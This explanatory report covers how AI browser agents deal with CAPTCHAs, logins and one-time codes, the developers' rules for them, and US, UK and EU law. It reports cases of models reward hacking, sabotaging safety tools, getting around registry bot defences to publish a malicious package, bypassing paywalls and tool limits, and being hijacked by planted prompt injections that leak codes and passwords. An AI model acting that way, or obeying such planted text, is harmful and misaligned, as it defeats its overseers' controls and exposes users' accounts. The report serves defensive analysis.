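A model that learns one bad habit can develop others. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* summarises a November 2025 paper in which Anthropic's researchers trained an experimental model on real coding tasks. The model learned to cheat on them, then began to hide its intentions and sabotage safety tools, which nobody had trained it to do. Another result in the paper gives some support to people who favour letting agents solve CAPTCHAs. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it still cheated, but the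 wider misbehaviour largely went away. By analogy, a model that learned to solve CAPTCHAs only with clear permission might not learn to ignore other checks.

Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of a test that went wrong describes a more dramatic case. Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, was doing a hacking exercise against a fictional company. Its instructions stated that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access. The model planned to publish a malicious software package that one of the fictional company's users would install. To do this, it needed an account on PyPI, the public registry that supplies most Python software, and PyPI has defences against automated sign-ups.

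When the model met those defences, it wrote that the bot protection "smells like the REAL internet". In its next step, it wrote that uploading to the real PyPI would be a real attack and not okay, but then concluded that it was probably in a simulation. It went on to try many email providers and look for a phone number and the money to pay for one. *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too* (Capelouto, 2026) reports that PyPI's CAPTCHA stumped the model, but the difficulty was evidently temporary, because the model did register an account.

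The model then published three versions of the package, and 15 outside machines installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages to look for malware. One of those machines leaked its credentials, and the model used them to get into a company's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

The model took about 1,330 of the run's 1,881 actions between choosing this plan and the first upload, and it spent much of that time on sign-up requirements. Those requirements made the attack slow and laborious but didn't stop it. A spammer would probably have given up and tried an easier site, but nothing in the model's task seems to have made the extra effort a reason to stop.

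Anthropic's researchers also replayed parts of the run and questioned the model. At one point, when it had estimated a 5% chance that its target was real, they asked why it was going ahead anyway. It lowered the estimate, and wrote that opening a throwaway account was not itself the harmful act and that it would abort if it met genuine-looking identity verification. So it treated the sign-up checks as minor ones it could get past, and reserved its caution for a more serious check later. A rule that lets agents solve CAPTCHAs but requires them to stop at stronger checks depends on the agent to draw much the same distinction in the right place.

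Still, the episode is weak evidence of how an agent would behave when booking a restaurant. The model's task was to attack something, it ran without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its released products, and it was told that the environment was a simulation. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. It found no single root cause, and the slanted reasoning it saw in the model did not become more common during training. In a simulated version of the exercise, two newer models took seriously harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5.

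Anthropic's next report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), is closer to everyday use. It describes four kinds of behaviour. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. It also worked around restrictions to reach data that required an access token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool.

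Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, reports that Claude searched a state agency's database without paying and sent an invented tip to a police department, among other examples. Anthropic says the real-world impact was minimal, but it has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its new monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Rijo points out that Anthropic's report doesn't give the number of incidents or of transcripts reviewed, so outsiders can't tell how often this happens.

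Searching the database without paying is similar to solving a CAPTCHA, though none of the four categories is about CAPTCHAs. The agent got around a barrier to the answer when it could have told the user that the data cost money. Anthropic likewise wrote in an April 2026 risk report that an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, sometimes took concerning actions to get around obstacles to its tasks.

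So agents do sometimes treat restrictions as obstacles. Nobody has shown that they learned this from CAPTCHAs, or that making them refuse CAPTCHAs would stop it. But the argument gives developers some reason for caution, because it is harder to teach a model to stop at barriers while making an exception for one that agents meet all the time.

### What the developers' rules say

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all publish rules for their browser agents. All three prefer to involve the user at sensitive steps, but only Anthropic's current rule for users mentions CAPTCHAs.

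| Agent | At a CAPTCHA | At a login |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's cloud browser in ChatGPT | No specific rule; asks the user to take over if it gets stuck | The user signs in through a secure form and completes any two-factor step |
| Anthropic's Claude in Chrome, run from Claude Code | Pauses and asks the user to handle it | Pauses and asks the user to handle it |
| Google's auto browse in Chrome | No specific rule; asks the user to take over steps she must complete personally | Signs in with saved passwords if the user permits it; in a remote browser, stops until she takes over |

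Anthropic has the clearest rule. According to its documentation for Claude Code, a programming tool that can control the user's browser, Claude pauses at a login page or CAPTCHA and asks the user to handle it manually. For logins, a newer option lets the password manager 1Password fill in the login details without showing them to Claude, after the user approves with a fingerprint or face.

OpenAI's rule used to be more explicit. The July 2026 version of *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* warned that if a site presented a CAPTCHA, the task might stop and the page might go back to the user for review. The agent couldn't sign in to websites then. The current version allows sign-ins and no longer mentions CAPTCHAs. It says that some sites have security measures against automated browsers, and suggests that blocked users try another site or open the page in their own browser. It doesn't make clear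 whether the agent will try a CAPTCHA before deciding that it is stuck.

According to Google's help page, the agent may ask the user to take over to finalise a payment, accept terms of service or create an account. Sign-up pages often have CAPTCHAs, so the user may well solve some of them after taking over.

Google's *Introducing the Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model* lists bypassing CAPTCHAs among potentially high-risk actions, alongside controlling medical devices. Google lets developers who build their own agents on the model make them refuse such actions or ask first. VentureBeat reports that, at a CAPTCHA tick box, the model proposes the click but flags it as needing the user's confirmation.

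Having an agent click a CAPTCHA checkbox with the user's approval falls between solving the CAPTCHA for the user and handing it over to them. This is better than clicking without telling the user, because they know about the CAPTCHA and have agreed to the click. But approving a click takes less effort than solving a puzzle, and a user who has approved many clicks may stop reading the requests. The site's operator also doesn't learn that software made the click.

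None of the three help pages makes an exception for users who can't solve a CAPTCHA. Under Anthropic's rule as written, Claude would ask a blind user to solve a picture grid.

### Whether agents keep to the rules

The July 2025 tick box shows how an agent can pass a CAPTCHA even though its developer promises to keep users in control. According to Tyson, OpenAI said ChatGPT agent would ask permission "before taking actions of consequence". OpenAI's help page, *ChatGPT agent*, told users the agent would pause at logins so they could take over. Ticking the box wasn't a login, and apparently the agent didn't treat it as consequential either. OpenAI has since withdrawn the product and now directs users to its cloud browser.

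MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature*, from August 2026, reports that the agent needed a person to log in to a site with a CAPTCHA. Sometimes, though, the controls had frozen when the agent asked the reviewer to take over, or the login panel never appeared. These failures matter to the case against solving CAPTCHAs, because users whose handovers keep failing have a good reason to look for an agent that never asks them to take over.

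In a well-known example, Willison (2025), in *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use can solve Google’s own CAPTCHAs*, described a demonstration in which Google's model seemed to solve several of Google's own picture grids without asking. He later withdrew the post, so it isn't evidence that the model ignored its rule.

Even a clear rule may lose its effect during a long task. In its work on Mythos 5, Anthropic replayed a run from points near the model's harmful actions and inserted a reminder not to touch any system outside its task. Without the reminder, the model never stopped. When the reminder was the last thing it had read, it stopped at once in 90% of replays. It stopped in 55% when it had taken one more turn since the reminder, and in 40% after three turns.

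Those replays began in the middle of an attack, so an agent booking a restaurant might well follow its instructions for longer. But browser tasks can take dozens of steps, and a CAPTCHA rule given only at the start may have little influence by the time a puzzle appears. A developer would do better to repeat the rule when the agent reaches the puzzle, or to enforce it with separate software that can block the click.

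Anthropic now does something similar in its own testing. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that checks models' actions for attempts to escape a test environment. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

Google's *Computer use*, the documentation for its newer Gemini models, describes a safety system for outside developers who build browser agents. The system can mark each proposed action as allowed, blocked or in need of the user's confirmation. But the developer's own program carries out the action, and it waits for the user only if the developer has written it to do so.

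## What computer-access law and site terms allow

If a user lets an agent shop in her Amazon account and Amazon objects, her permission will probably protect the agent's developer from liability under US hacking law, as long as the agent works through the browser on her own computer. Her permission doesn't override Amazon's terms, so Amazon can still block the agent or close her account. A developer that runs the agent on its own servers has a weaker legal defense once Amazon has told it to stop.

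These answers come mostly from Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, the company behind the Comet browser, and from an older case about Facebook.

### The quarrel over Comet

Comet works like any other browser but has an optional agent called the Assistant. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) describes how the Assistant responds when a user asks it to find something on Amazon. It takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. Only the browser on the user's computer communicates with Amazon.

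Amazon had told Perplexity before Comet's launch that its AI products weren't allowed in the store. Browsers identify themselves to sites with a short label called a user-agent string, and Perplexity chose not to give the Assistant a distinct label that Amazon could have used to block it. In a letter demanding that Perplexity stop, Amazon (2025) accused the company of passing Comet off as Google Chrome. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon also alleges that it put up a technical barrier on August 19, 2025, and that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that evaded it.

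Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California statute. To win a civil claim under the CFAA, a company must show that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation or beyond what it was authorised to do, obtained information from it, and caused at least $5,000 in losses within a year. Prosecutors can also bring criminal charges under the Act, and don't need to prove that loss for the basic offence. The California law covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer or causes someone else to access it, and the owner can sue.

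Perplexity compared the Assistant to Safari, which fills in a shopper's address and card details at checkout. Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025) reports that Perplexity also said users' login details stay on their own computers and never reach its servers. Amazon replied that an agent does far more than a browser that displays pages, and that Perplexity itself had likened the Assistant to an efficient human shopper.

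### The Facebook precedent

Amazon's best authority was *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, decided in 2016. Power Ventures ran a site that gathered people's social media accounts in one place. Users gave it their Facebook logins, and it used their accounts to send promotional messages. Facebook told Power Ventures to stop and blocked its internet addresses, but the company switched to new ones and carried on.

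The court thought the users' permission had arguably been enough at first, but not after Facebook expressly withdrew its own permission. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) summarises the rule that a platform can revoke a third party's access even when users have willingly shared their credentials, and that continuing after a cease-and-desist letter breaks the CFAA.

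The judges gave the example of a man whose friend lends him the key to her safe deposit box. If he turns up at the bank with a shotgun, the bank can throw him out and ban him. He can't walk back in on the grounds that his friend said he could open her box. The comparison suits Amazon well, since a customer's account is rather like a box on Amazon's premises. (It would suit Amazon better if shopping agents were as alarming as shotguns.)

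The court in *Power Ventures* also said that breaking a website's terms of use isn't enough by itself for liability under the CFAA. Facebook won because it had directly told Power Ventures to stop accessing its site.

### The rulings so far

Judge Maxine Chesney sided with Amazon on March 9, 2026, and ordered Perplexity to keep its agent out of customers' accounts. She found "strong evidence" that Perplexity entered the accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's, according to MediaPost's *Perplexity Presses Appeals Court To Scrap Amazon Ban*. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit put the order on hold about a week later while it considered Perplexity's appeal, so the order never took effect.

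On August 4, the Ninth Circuit threw out the order. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer, and the three judges read that word to mean a person, which excludes the Assistant because it is a tool. Perplexity, as a company, does count as a person under the Act, but its servers only received screenshots and sent back instructions, and never contacted Amazon's servers. The court therefore concluded that the user had accessed Amazon, with the Assistant's help. The California claim failed for the same reason.

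SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) explains that the judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the statute could expose ordinary shoppers to criminal liability for helping Perplexity gain access, and doubted that Congress had wanted that. When a criminal statute is truly ambiguous, courts read it in the defendant's favour.

Amazon's evidence of harm didn't persuade the judges either. Amazon argued that the Assistant made shopping on its site worse, but the judges thought users would blame the Assistant they had chosen to use. The judges also found only limited evidence of a security risk.

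On August 18, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, FindLaw reports. The court refused on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), and the August ruling stayed in place. The case went back to the district court because the appeal concerned only the temporary order.

Amazon then filed an amended complaint on September 21, which relies on contract law rather than hacking law, according to Constantin (2026) in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. Amazon also accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that its own servers contradicted. If that refers to whether Perplexity's servers ever contacted Amazon's, it matters because the August ruling depended on that question.

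### What the August ruling didn't decide

The Ninth Circuit held that the user was the visitor, so Perplexity didn't need permission to visit. The court therefore never decided whether a user's permission outweighs a site's objection. *Power Ventures* is still good law for a company that visits a site itself.

The judges stressed that their decision was narrow. They wrote that they did "not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and they left open whether Perplexity might be liable in other ways. *Tool or Intruder?* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, advises developers that a court may rule differently if an agent contacts a site directly from the developer's servers.

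That is a serious limit, because many agents run on their developers' servers. Claude in Chrome works in the user's own browser, much as Comet does, but OpenAI's cloud browser runs on remote machines. If Amazon demanded in writing that OpenAI stay out, OpenAI's position would be closer to Power Ventures' than Perplexity's was. OpenAI could still argue that the user directs every task and that its servers are just part of the user's tool. The August ruling doesn't exclude that argument, but a developer would be unwise to rely on it.

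The ruling also raises the question of whether Amazon could accuse the user of hacking, if she is the one accessing its site. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, raises this in comments on a post by McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. Amazon probably couldn't while her account is open. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that someone who is allowed into part of a computer doesn't break the CFAA by using that access for an improper purpose. By extension, a customer who may open her own order history doesn't break the law merely by using a tool that the shop dislikes. Her position would be worse if Amazon had closed her account and she had the agent get back in some other way.

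### Breaking a site's terms

A footnote in the August opinion preserves Amazon's right to control access through its terms of service. A claim for breach of those terms is a contract claim, so it can't lead to prison. To win, the site must generally show that the user agreed to the terms and broke them, and that the breach caused it some loss. Few companies would sue a customer for letting software make a purchase, and they are much more likely to cancel the order or suspend the account.

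Losing an account may still be a greater threat to a shopper than a lawsuit, which she will never face. An account can hold years of purchases, gift card balances and saved documents, and the company usually decides by itself whether to close it.

Amazon has enforced its site terms against an AI agent without going to court. In September 2026 it asked Meta to remove Amazon from Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, and began blocking Muse when Meta declined. Customers who sent Muse to shop saw a message saying that access by an unauthorised agent broke Amazon's Conditions of Use, which the customers had accepted. Constantin reports that Amazon complains that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta had said at launch that Muse can't see people's passwords or payment methods, which go into secure storage.

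A developer may not have agreed to a site's terms, at least not in the way an account holder has. But the site can try other claims. Ropes & Gray mentions unfair competition and trespass to chattels, which is interference with someone else's property, in this case a server.

*hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* shows that scraping can breach a site's terms even when it doesn't break hacking law. The Ninth Circuit held that hiQ's collection of data from public LinkedIn profiles wasn't access without authorisation. The district court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping and using fake profiles, and hiQ agreed to a judgment that included $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban. A customer's agent reading a public page is very different from hiQ's business, but developers should still take the risk of a contract claim into account.

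Goldman doubts there is an easy answer. If courts strictly enforce every site's terms, people could face legal trouble for visiting sites whose rules they never read. But without strict enforcement, a company that has clearly said it doesn't want agents has little legal recourse against them.

### When a CAPTCHA is a lock in copyright law

None of this deals with CAPTCHAs specifically, but section 1201 of the US Copyright Act might. Congress added it in 1998, mainly to stop people breaking the copy protection on films and music. It forbids circumventing a technological measure that effectively controls access to a copyrighted work. To circumvent means to avoid, bypass, remove, deactivate or impair the measure without the copyright owner's authority. A separate rule forbids supplying tools that are primarily designed or marketed for circumvention, or that have little other commercial use.

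In *Ticketmaster v. RMG Technologies* (2007), a federal court in California applied this law to a CAPTCHA. RMG had supplied software that ticket brokers used to buy tickets automatically. The court found that Ticketmaster's CAPTCHA controlled access to a copyrighted work, because users had to solve it to reach the ticket-buying pages, which were protected by copyright. It ordered RMG to stop while the case continued. The court didn't base that order on Ticketmaster's hacking claim, because the company hadn't shown the required $5,000 loss.

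That ruling was preliminary and came from a single trial court, so other judges don't have to follow it. It is still the obvious case for a site to cite. Goldman wonders how it fits with the Perplexity decision. On his reading, RMG's customers operated the software, so the Ninth Circuit's reasoning might suggest that Ticketmaster should have sued the customers instead. But section 1201 also prohibits supplying a circumvention tool, so a site can bring a copyright claim against a developer even when the developer's customers are the ones visiting the site.

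Two later lawsuits apply the same idea to search results. Reddit sued the scraping company SerpApi, two other data firms and Perplexity in October 2025, and Google sued SerpApi that December. Both complaints allege that the defendants bypassed SearchGuard, Google's system for keeping automated visitors out of its search results. Reddit's complaint relies on a broader reading of the law than Google's, since Google owned the barrier and Reddit's users wrote the posts. If courts accept the theory, invisible checks could count as locks too, and an agent might break one just by browsing in a way that looks human.

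A single agent acting for one customer could fall within section 1201, but the site's claim would depend partly on where the CAPTCHA appears. A CAPTCHA in front of an article controls access to a copyrighted work, while one that appears when the user presses "book" on a page she has already read controls a booking, which isn't a copyrighted work. In the second case, the site would have to point to something protected on the next page, as Ticketmaster did.

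It is also unclear whether giving a correct answer counts as circumvention. An agent that clicks every traffic light has followed the page's instructions. In 2004, a federal court in New York held that using someone else's valid password without permission wasn't circumvention, because the intruder had used the password system as its owner designed it. A site's owner could reply that they authorised only humans to solve the CAPTCHA. That argument seems reasonable when the page includes the words "verify you are human", and weaker when it doesn't specify who may answer. The developer of a general shopping agent has a further defence to the tools rule, because the agent isn't primarily designed to beat CAPTCHAs, unlike a paid solving service, which has no other purpose.

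Anyone injured by a violation can sue and can choose statutory damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention. Sites in the Ninth Circuit don't have to show that the defendant infringed a copyright after gaining access. Prosecutors must also prove that the defendant acted wilfully and for commercial advantage or private financial gain. A user booking a restaurant table is not a plausible criminal defendant, but a developer that sells subscriptions to its agent could be.

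### Tickets

A separate law, the Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act of 2016, covers tickets to public events such as concerts, plays and sports matches at venues that hold more than 200 people. It forbids circumventing a security measure that a ticket seller uses to enforce its posted purchase limits or to protect its posted rules on the order in which people may buy. It also forbids people from selling tickets obtained this way if they took part in the circumvention, or knew or should have known about it.

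The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the Act and can seek penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. State attorneys general can also sue on behalf of their residents, but Ticketmaster and disappointed fans can't sue under the Act.

Congress was thinking of brokers who buy hundreds of seats to resell, and the FTC's first cases, in 2021, were against three New York brokers. But the ban on circumvention has no minimum number of tickets and doesn't require a plan to resell them. If an agent buys two tickets for its user where the limit is four, but solves a CAPTCHA that protects the queue, it may still have circumvented a measure that keeps the buying order fair. The FTC is unlikely to pursue one fan, but it is more likely to pursue a developer whose agent does this for 100,000 fans. Letting an agent solve a CAPTCHA in a ticket queue is therefore a bad idea, even if the user plans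 to attend the show.

### The UK and the EU

UK law gives less weight to who accessed the computer. Section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to make a computer perform any function with intent to secure access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. Access is unauthorised when the person neither controls access of that kind nor has consent from someone who does. A developer whose server tells a browser where to click might well be making a computer perform a function, so Perplexity's winning argument could fail in the UK. The prosecution would still have to show that the account holder couldn't give the necessary consent. The offence requires no minimum loss, but section 1 gives the site no right to sue.

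The EU's minimum standard is narrower. Directive 2013/40 requires member states to criminalise intentional access to a system without right by infringing a security measure, at least in cases that aren't minor. Opening one's own account with one's own password hardly fits that description, though getting around a site's block on the agent fits better. National laws can be stricter.

UK and EU copyright law also protects technological measures, and a civil claim against someone who circumvents one requires that they knew, or had reasonable grounds to know, what they were doing. UK and EU ticket rules restrict fans less than the BOTS Act does. The UK's 2018 regulations make it an offence to use software to obtain more tickets than the seller allows, but only if the aim is someone's financial gain. EU consumer law bans traders from reselling tickets they bought by using automated means to get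 around purchase limits or other buying rules. Neither ticket rule covers an agent that buys two tickets for its user's own use.

The table applies these rules to one agent acting for one real customer. Several entries are predictions because courts have decided few cases about agents.

| Situation | US hacking law | If the agent solves a CAPTCHA in the US | Site terms | UK and EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
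| Public page | Very low risk | Possible copyright claim if the CAPTCHA guards the page's content | Site may block the agent | Low risk unless the agent gets around a block |
| User's own account, no objection from the site | User's permission is probably enough | Possible copyright claim, but weak if the CAPTCHA guards only an action | Depends on the terms; the site may suspend the account | Low risk |
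| User's own account, after the site objects | Probably lawful in the user's own browser; risky for a developer whose servers contact the site | Stronger claim, because the site has clearly refused permission | Probably a breach if the terms ban agents; a block or closed account is likely | Possible offence in the UK; in the EU, mainly if the agent gets around a security measure |
| Ticket purchase within the limit | Same as for the user's own account | May break the BOTS Act if the CAPTCHA protects the queue | Seller may cancel the tickets | Outside the specific ticket rules if the user isn't reselling |

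## One-time codes and authenticator secrets

If an agent holds its user's password and can also fetch her one-time codes, a thief who compromises the agent can get both. She can avoid this by entering each code herself, or by using a password manager that fills in codes where the agent can't see them. Both methods protect the login, but they don't protect what the agent can reach once it is logged in.

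### How a code reaches an agent

A user can type a code into the chat for the agent to copy onto the login page. She can also give the agent access to her email or text messages, let a password manager fill in the code, or give the agent the secret that an authenticator app uses to generate codes.

CloudCruise's *Two-Factor Authentication*, a help page from a company that provides browser agents, recommends storing the authenticator secret with the company so agents can log in without anyone's help. CloudCruise can also supply a phone number and inbox for each login, which the customer registers with the site in place of their own. When neither is possible, the agent waits up to five minutes for a person to send the code.

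A one-time code typed into the chat still shows that someone with access to the user's phone or mailbox took part in the login. But that person may not know where the agent will enter the code. If the agent is on a fake copy of a site's login page, it may enter the code there, and whoever runs the copy can use it on the real page. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* warns that one-time codes aren't phishing-resistant, and it lets sites accept a texted code for up to ten minutes.

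An agent that reads a texted code and types it into the login page may break NIST's rules. Those rules count a text message as a separate channel only if the device doesn't leak information between that channel and the login page without the person's participation, and the agent arguably causes such a leak.

An agent with access to a user's mailbox can read password-reset links for the user's other accounts as well as one-time codes. A mail rule that forwards only one shop's codes to the agent would expose much less.

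### How an authenticator app computes a code

Most authenticator apps use a method called TOTP, short for time-based one-time password. M'Raihi, Machani and colleagues (2011), in *TOTP*, set out the calculation:

1. When the user sets up the app, the site and the app agree on a random secret, *K*. The site usually shows it as a QR code, which the phone scans. Both sides keep a copy.
2. To produce a code, the app counts how many 30-second steps have passed since the start of 1970. It divides the number of seconds by 30 and rounds down to get *T*. After 59 seconds *T* was 1, and after 60 seconds it was 2.
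3. The app feeds *K* and *T* into HMAC-SHA-1, a function whose output nobody can feasibly predict without *K*. It then shortens the output to a few digits, usually six. In symbols, the code is Truncate(HMAC-SHA-1(*K*, *T*)).
4. The site does the same calculation with its own copy of *K* and checks that the digits match. It should accept a code from at most one step earlier, to allow for delays, and must refuse a code that has already worked once.

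Anyone can work out *T*, which was 59,882,400 everywhere in the world at noon UTC on December 5, 2026. *K* is the only secret in the calculation, which doesn't require a phone or a person. A program that has *K* produces the same digits as the user's phone, so anyone with *K* can supply the second factor. Copying *K* leaves the original in place, so the user won't notice anything missing.

Losing an authenticator secret is much worse than losing a one-time code. A stolen secret produces valid codes until someone replaces it, while a stolen code works only once, and for about a minute at most, if the site follows the specification. Guessing a code is unlikely to work because NIST caps consecutive wrong attempts at 100, which gives a thief roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting a six-digit code.

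### Two factors in one place

Two-factor authentication works well when a thief has to steal a user's password and her codes separately. If a thief has a 1% chance of getting each over a year, and the two are independent, the chance of getting both is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%.

Now suppose she gives an agent both the password and the source of the codes, and an attacker has a 1% chance of hijacking the agent. Hijacking the agent exposes both factors, so the risk to the account rises from 0.01% to about 1%.

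If she gives the agent only the password, the thief has two ways to get it, with a combined chance of about 2%, but still needs the code. The chance of getting both is about 0.02%, so sharing the password alone doubles the risk that someone can log in as her. Sharing both multiplies that risk by a hundred.

These numbers are illustrative, and real factors are not fully independent even without an agent. A fake login page can collect a password and a code together, and many people keep their passwords on the same phone as their authenticator app. The real increase is therefore probably smaller than a hundredfold. But the agent adds a weak point that both factors share, and it routinely reads text written by strangers.

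### How often attackers can hijack an agent

*Agentic Browser Security* (Chaikin and Sahib, August 2025) showed that a hijacked agent can give away a one-time code. A user asked Comet, Perplexity's browser, to summarise a Reddit page that contained a planted comment. The comment made Comet read a login code in the user's Gmail and post it, with the user's email address, where the attacker could see it, which was enough to take over the user's Perplexity account. Chaikin and Sahib work for Brave, which makes a rival browser. Perplexity issued a fix, which Brave later found to be incomplete.

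Demonstrating an attack doesn't show how often it works. *Manipulating LLM Web Agents with Indirect Prompt Injection Attack* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers tuned one piece of planted text on eight login pages, then tried it on 11 others. The agent leaked the username or password on six of the 11. The experiment simulated a malicious browser extension, which could probably steal a password without an agent's help, so the more worrying result is that the same text worked on sites it wasn't written for.

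*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents carry private data from one site to another. The agent first did a task involving private information on one imitation website, then visited a second that contained planted instructions. A trial counted as a leak only if the agent wrote the attacker's exact target data into the second site. When the data came from an email page, Comet leaked it in 31 of 45 trials and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas in 12 of 15. These rates are rough because each pairing of sites had only three trials.

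Saban (2026), in *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, got the opposite result. None of 140 handwritten attacks worked against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which is consistent with a true success rate of up to 2.6%. Saban attributes the high rates in other studies largely to attack text that software had optimised. That can't fully explain the difference, because Wang and colleagues' attacks on Comet were also handwritten, and some of them beat the same two models. Those attacks may have been easier to carry out because the agent already had the private data in its history and the user had asked it to write something on the second site anyway.

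In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much difference it makes to optimise planted instructions. They first tried a set of instructions, most of them found on real websites, on seven models across 1,024 tasks. When an attack failed, other AI models used the agent's response to rewrite the instructions, for up to 64 tries in all.

| Model | Original text | Up to 64 tries | Up to 64 tries, attacks that must change something |
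|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% | 28.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 78.8% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% | 83.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.0% | 93.6% | 82.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.9% | 95.0% | 90.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95.4% | 91.4% |

The last column is the most relevant to one-time codes because it covers attacks that had to change something in an application, which would presumably include posting a stolen code. It excludes attacks that only had to alter the agent's answer. Claude Sonnet 5 resisted most of the attacks in this column, but they succeeded against the four weakest models more than 80% of the time.

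Chen and colleagues helped the attacker by letting it watch how the agent responded, rerun the same task from the start, and target models in a test environment without the filters that finished products add. They also left out newer models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which may do better.

Developers' own figures are lower. Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each test environment, and 8.0% of attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 alone and 1.4% with the company's improved safeguards. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. It also notes that OpenAI has admitted prompt injection may never be fully solved.

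A score of zero depends on which attacks the tester tried. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that Sonnet 5 also resisted every attack in Anthropic's original browser evaluation, yet Chen and colleagues' rewritten attacks succeeded against the same model on nearly a third of tasks. Repeated attempts also help attackers. VentureBeat reports that one attack on Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface worked 17.8% of the time on a single try and 78.6% of the time within 200 tries. With safeguards, the 200-try figure was 57.1%.

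These rates apply only when an agent meets an attack. Suppose one task in 1,000 brings the agent to a page containing a well-made attack, and 8% of such attacks succeed. Over 1,000 tasks, the chance of at least one hijacking is about 7.7%. If 1.4% of attacks succeed, the chance is about 1.4%. The one in 1,000 is an assumption, but a 1% risk is plausible for an agent that works every day.

### Ways to keep the code from the agent

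The simplest protection is a handover, in which the agent pauses and the user enters the code on the page herself. She can see which site she is giving the code to, and the agent never needs access to her messages. A handover works with every kind of code and requires no new software. However, the user has to be present, so it doesn't work for tasks that run overnight while she is asleep.

A password manager can make this quicker, as 1Password does for Claude. *1Password for Claude* (Cohen and Culea, 2026) announced the feature for Mac users in July. 1Password's desktop app shows the user which login Claude is requesting and why. Once the user approves, the app fills in the password and code and submits the form. Claude stops reading the page until the app has finished. If the submission fails, 1Password clears the fields before Claude resumes reading.

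The software also checks the page's address against the one saved with the login, so it won't fill in anything on a copy of the shop's site. A user who types a code into the chat doesn't get that protection. Approval lasts for one session, and 1Password deletes the agent's access after nine hours at most. The codes it fills in come from authenticator secrets saved in the vault, so the user presumably has to handle texted and emailed codes.

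Installing a password manager doesn't provide this protection, and can make matters worse. Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* describes how a malicious calendar invitation led Comet to open a user's unlocked 1Password vault and send a saved password to the researchers. The researchers also got the agent to change the vault's own password. Two-factor authentication on the vault would have kept them from logging in to it later, but wouldn't have stopped the agent from reading its contents. Perplexity and 1Password responded with fixes, though The Decoder reports that users had to turn some of them on. 1Password's newer Agentic Mode hides the extension whenever a compatible agent controls the browser, and Anthropic says it is on by default.

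With 1Password for Claude, a login means the user approved it for this session. The shop can't see that approval, because it receives the same password and code it would get from an agent that held both. Both factors are also still stored in one vault, so anyone who breaks into the vault gets both. For an important account, a user could keep the authenticator secret in a separate app and enter the code herself.

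A user can also give the agent its own account, with a separate password and second factor. A small business might add an agent to its bookkeeping software as a user who can enter invoices but not pay them. The records then show what the agent did, and the owner can remove its access without changing anyone else's login. Storing the authenticator secret with the agent is reasonable here, because the code still stops an outsider who has only the password, and someone who hijacks the agent can do only what that account allows.

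Many consumer sites, however, have no way to add a second user. CloudCruise's dedicated phone numbers don't solve this, because they attach the agent's number to the customer's own account. The customer may then stop receiving codes on her own phone, where an unexpected one would have warned her that somebody had her password.

| Method | What a login shows about the user | What a hijacked agent exposes |
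|---|---|---|
| User enters the code on the page | Someone with her phone or mailbox took part | The open session |
| User types the code into the chat | The same, though she may not know which page gets the code | The open session and one short-lived code |
| Password manager fills in the code | She approved this login, though the site can't tell | The open session |
| Agent reads her mailbox or messages | At some point she gave the agent access | The open session, future codes and her other messages |
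| Agent holds the authenticator secret | At some point she gave the agent the secret | The open session and every code until she replaces the secret |
| Agent has its own account | Someone set up the account for the agent | Whatever that account can do |

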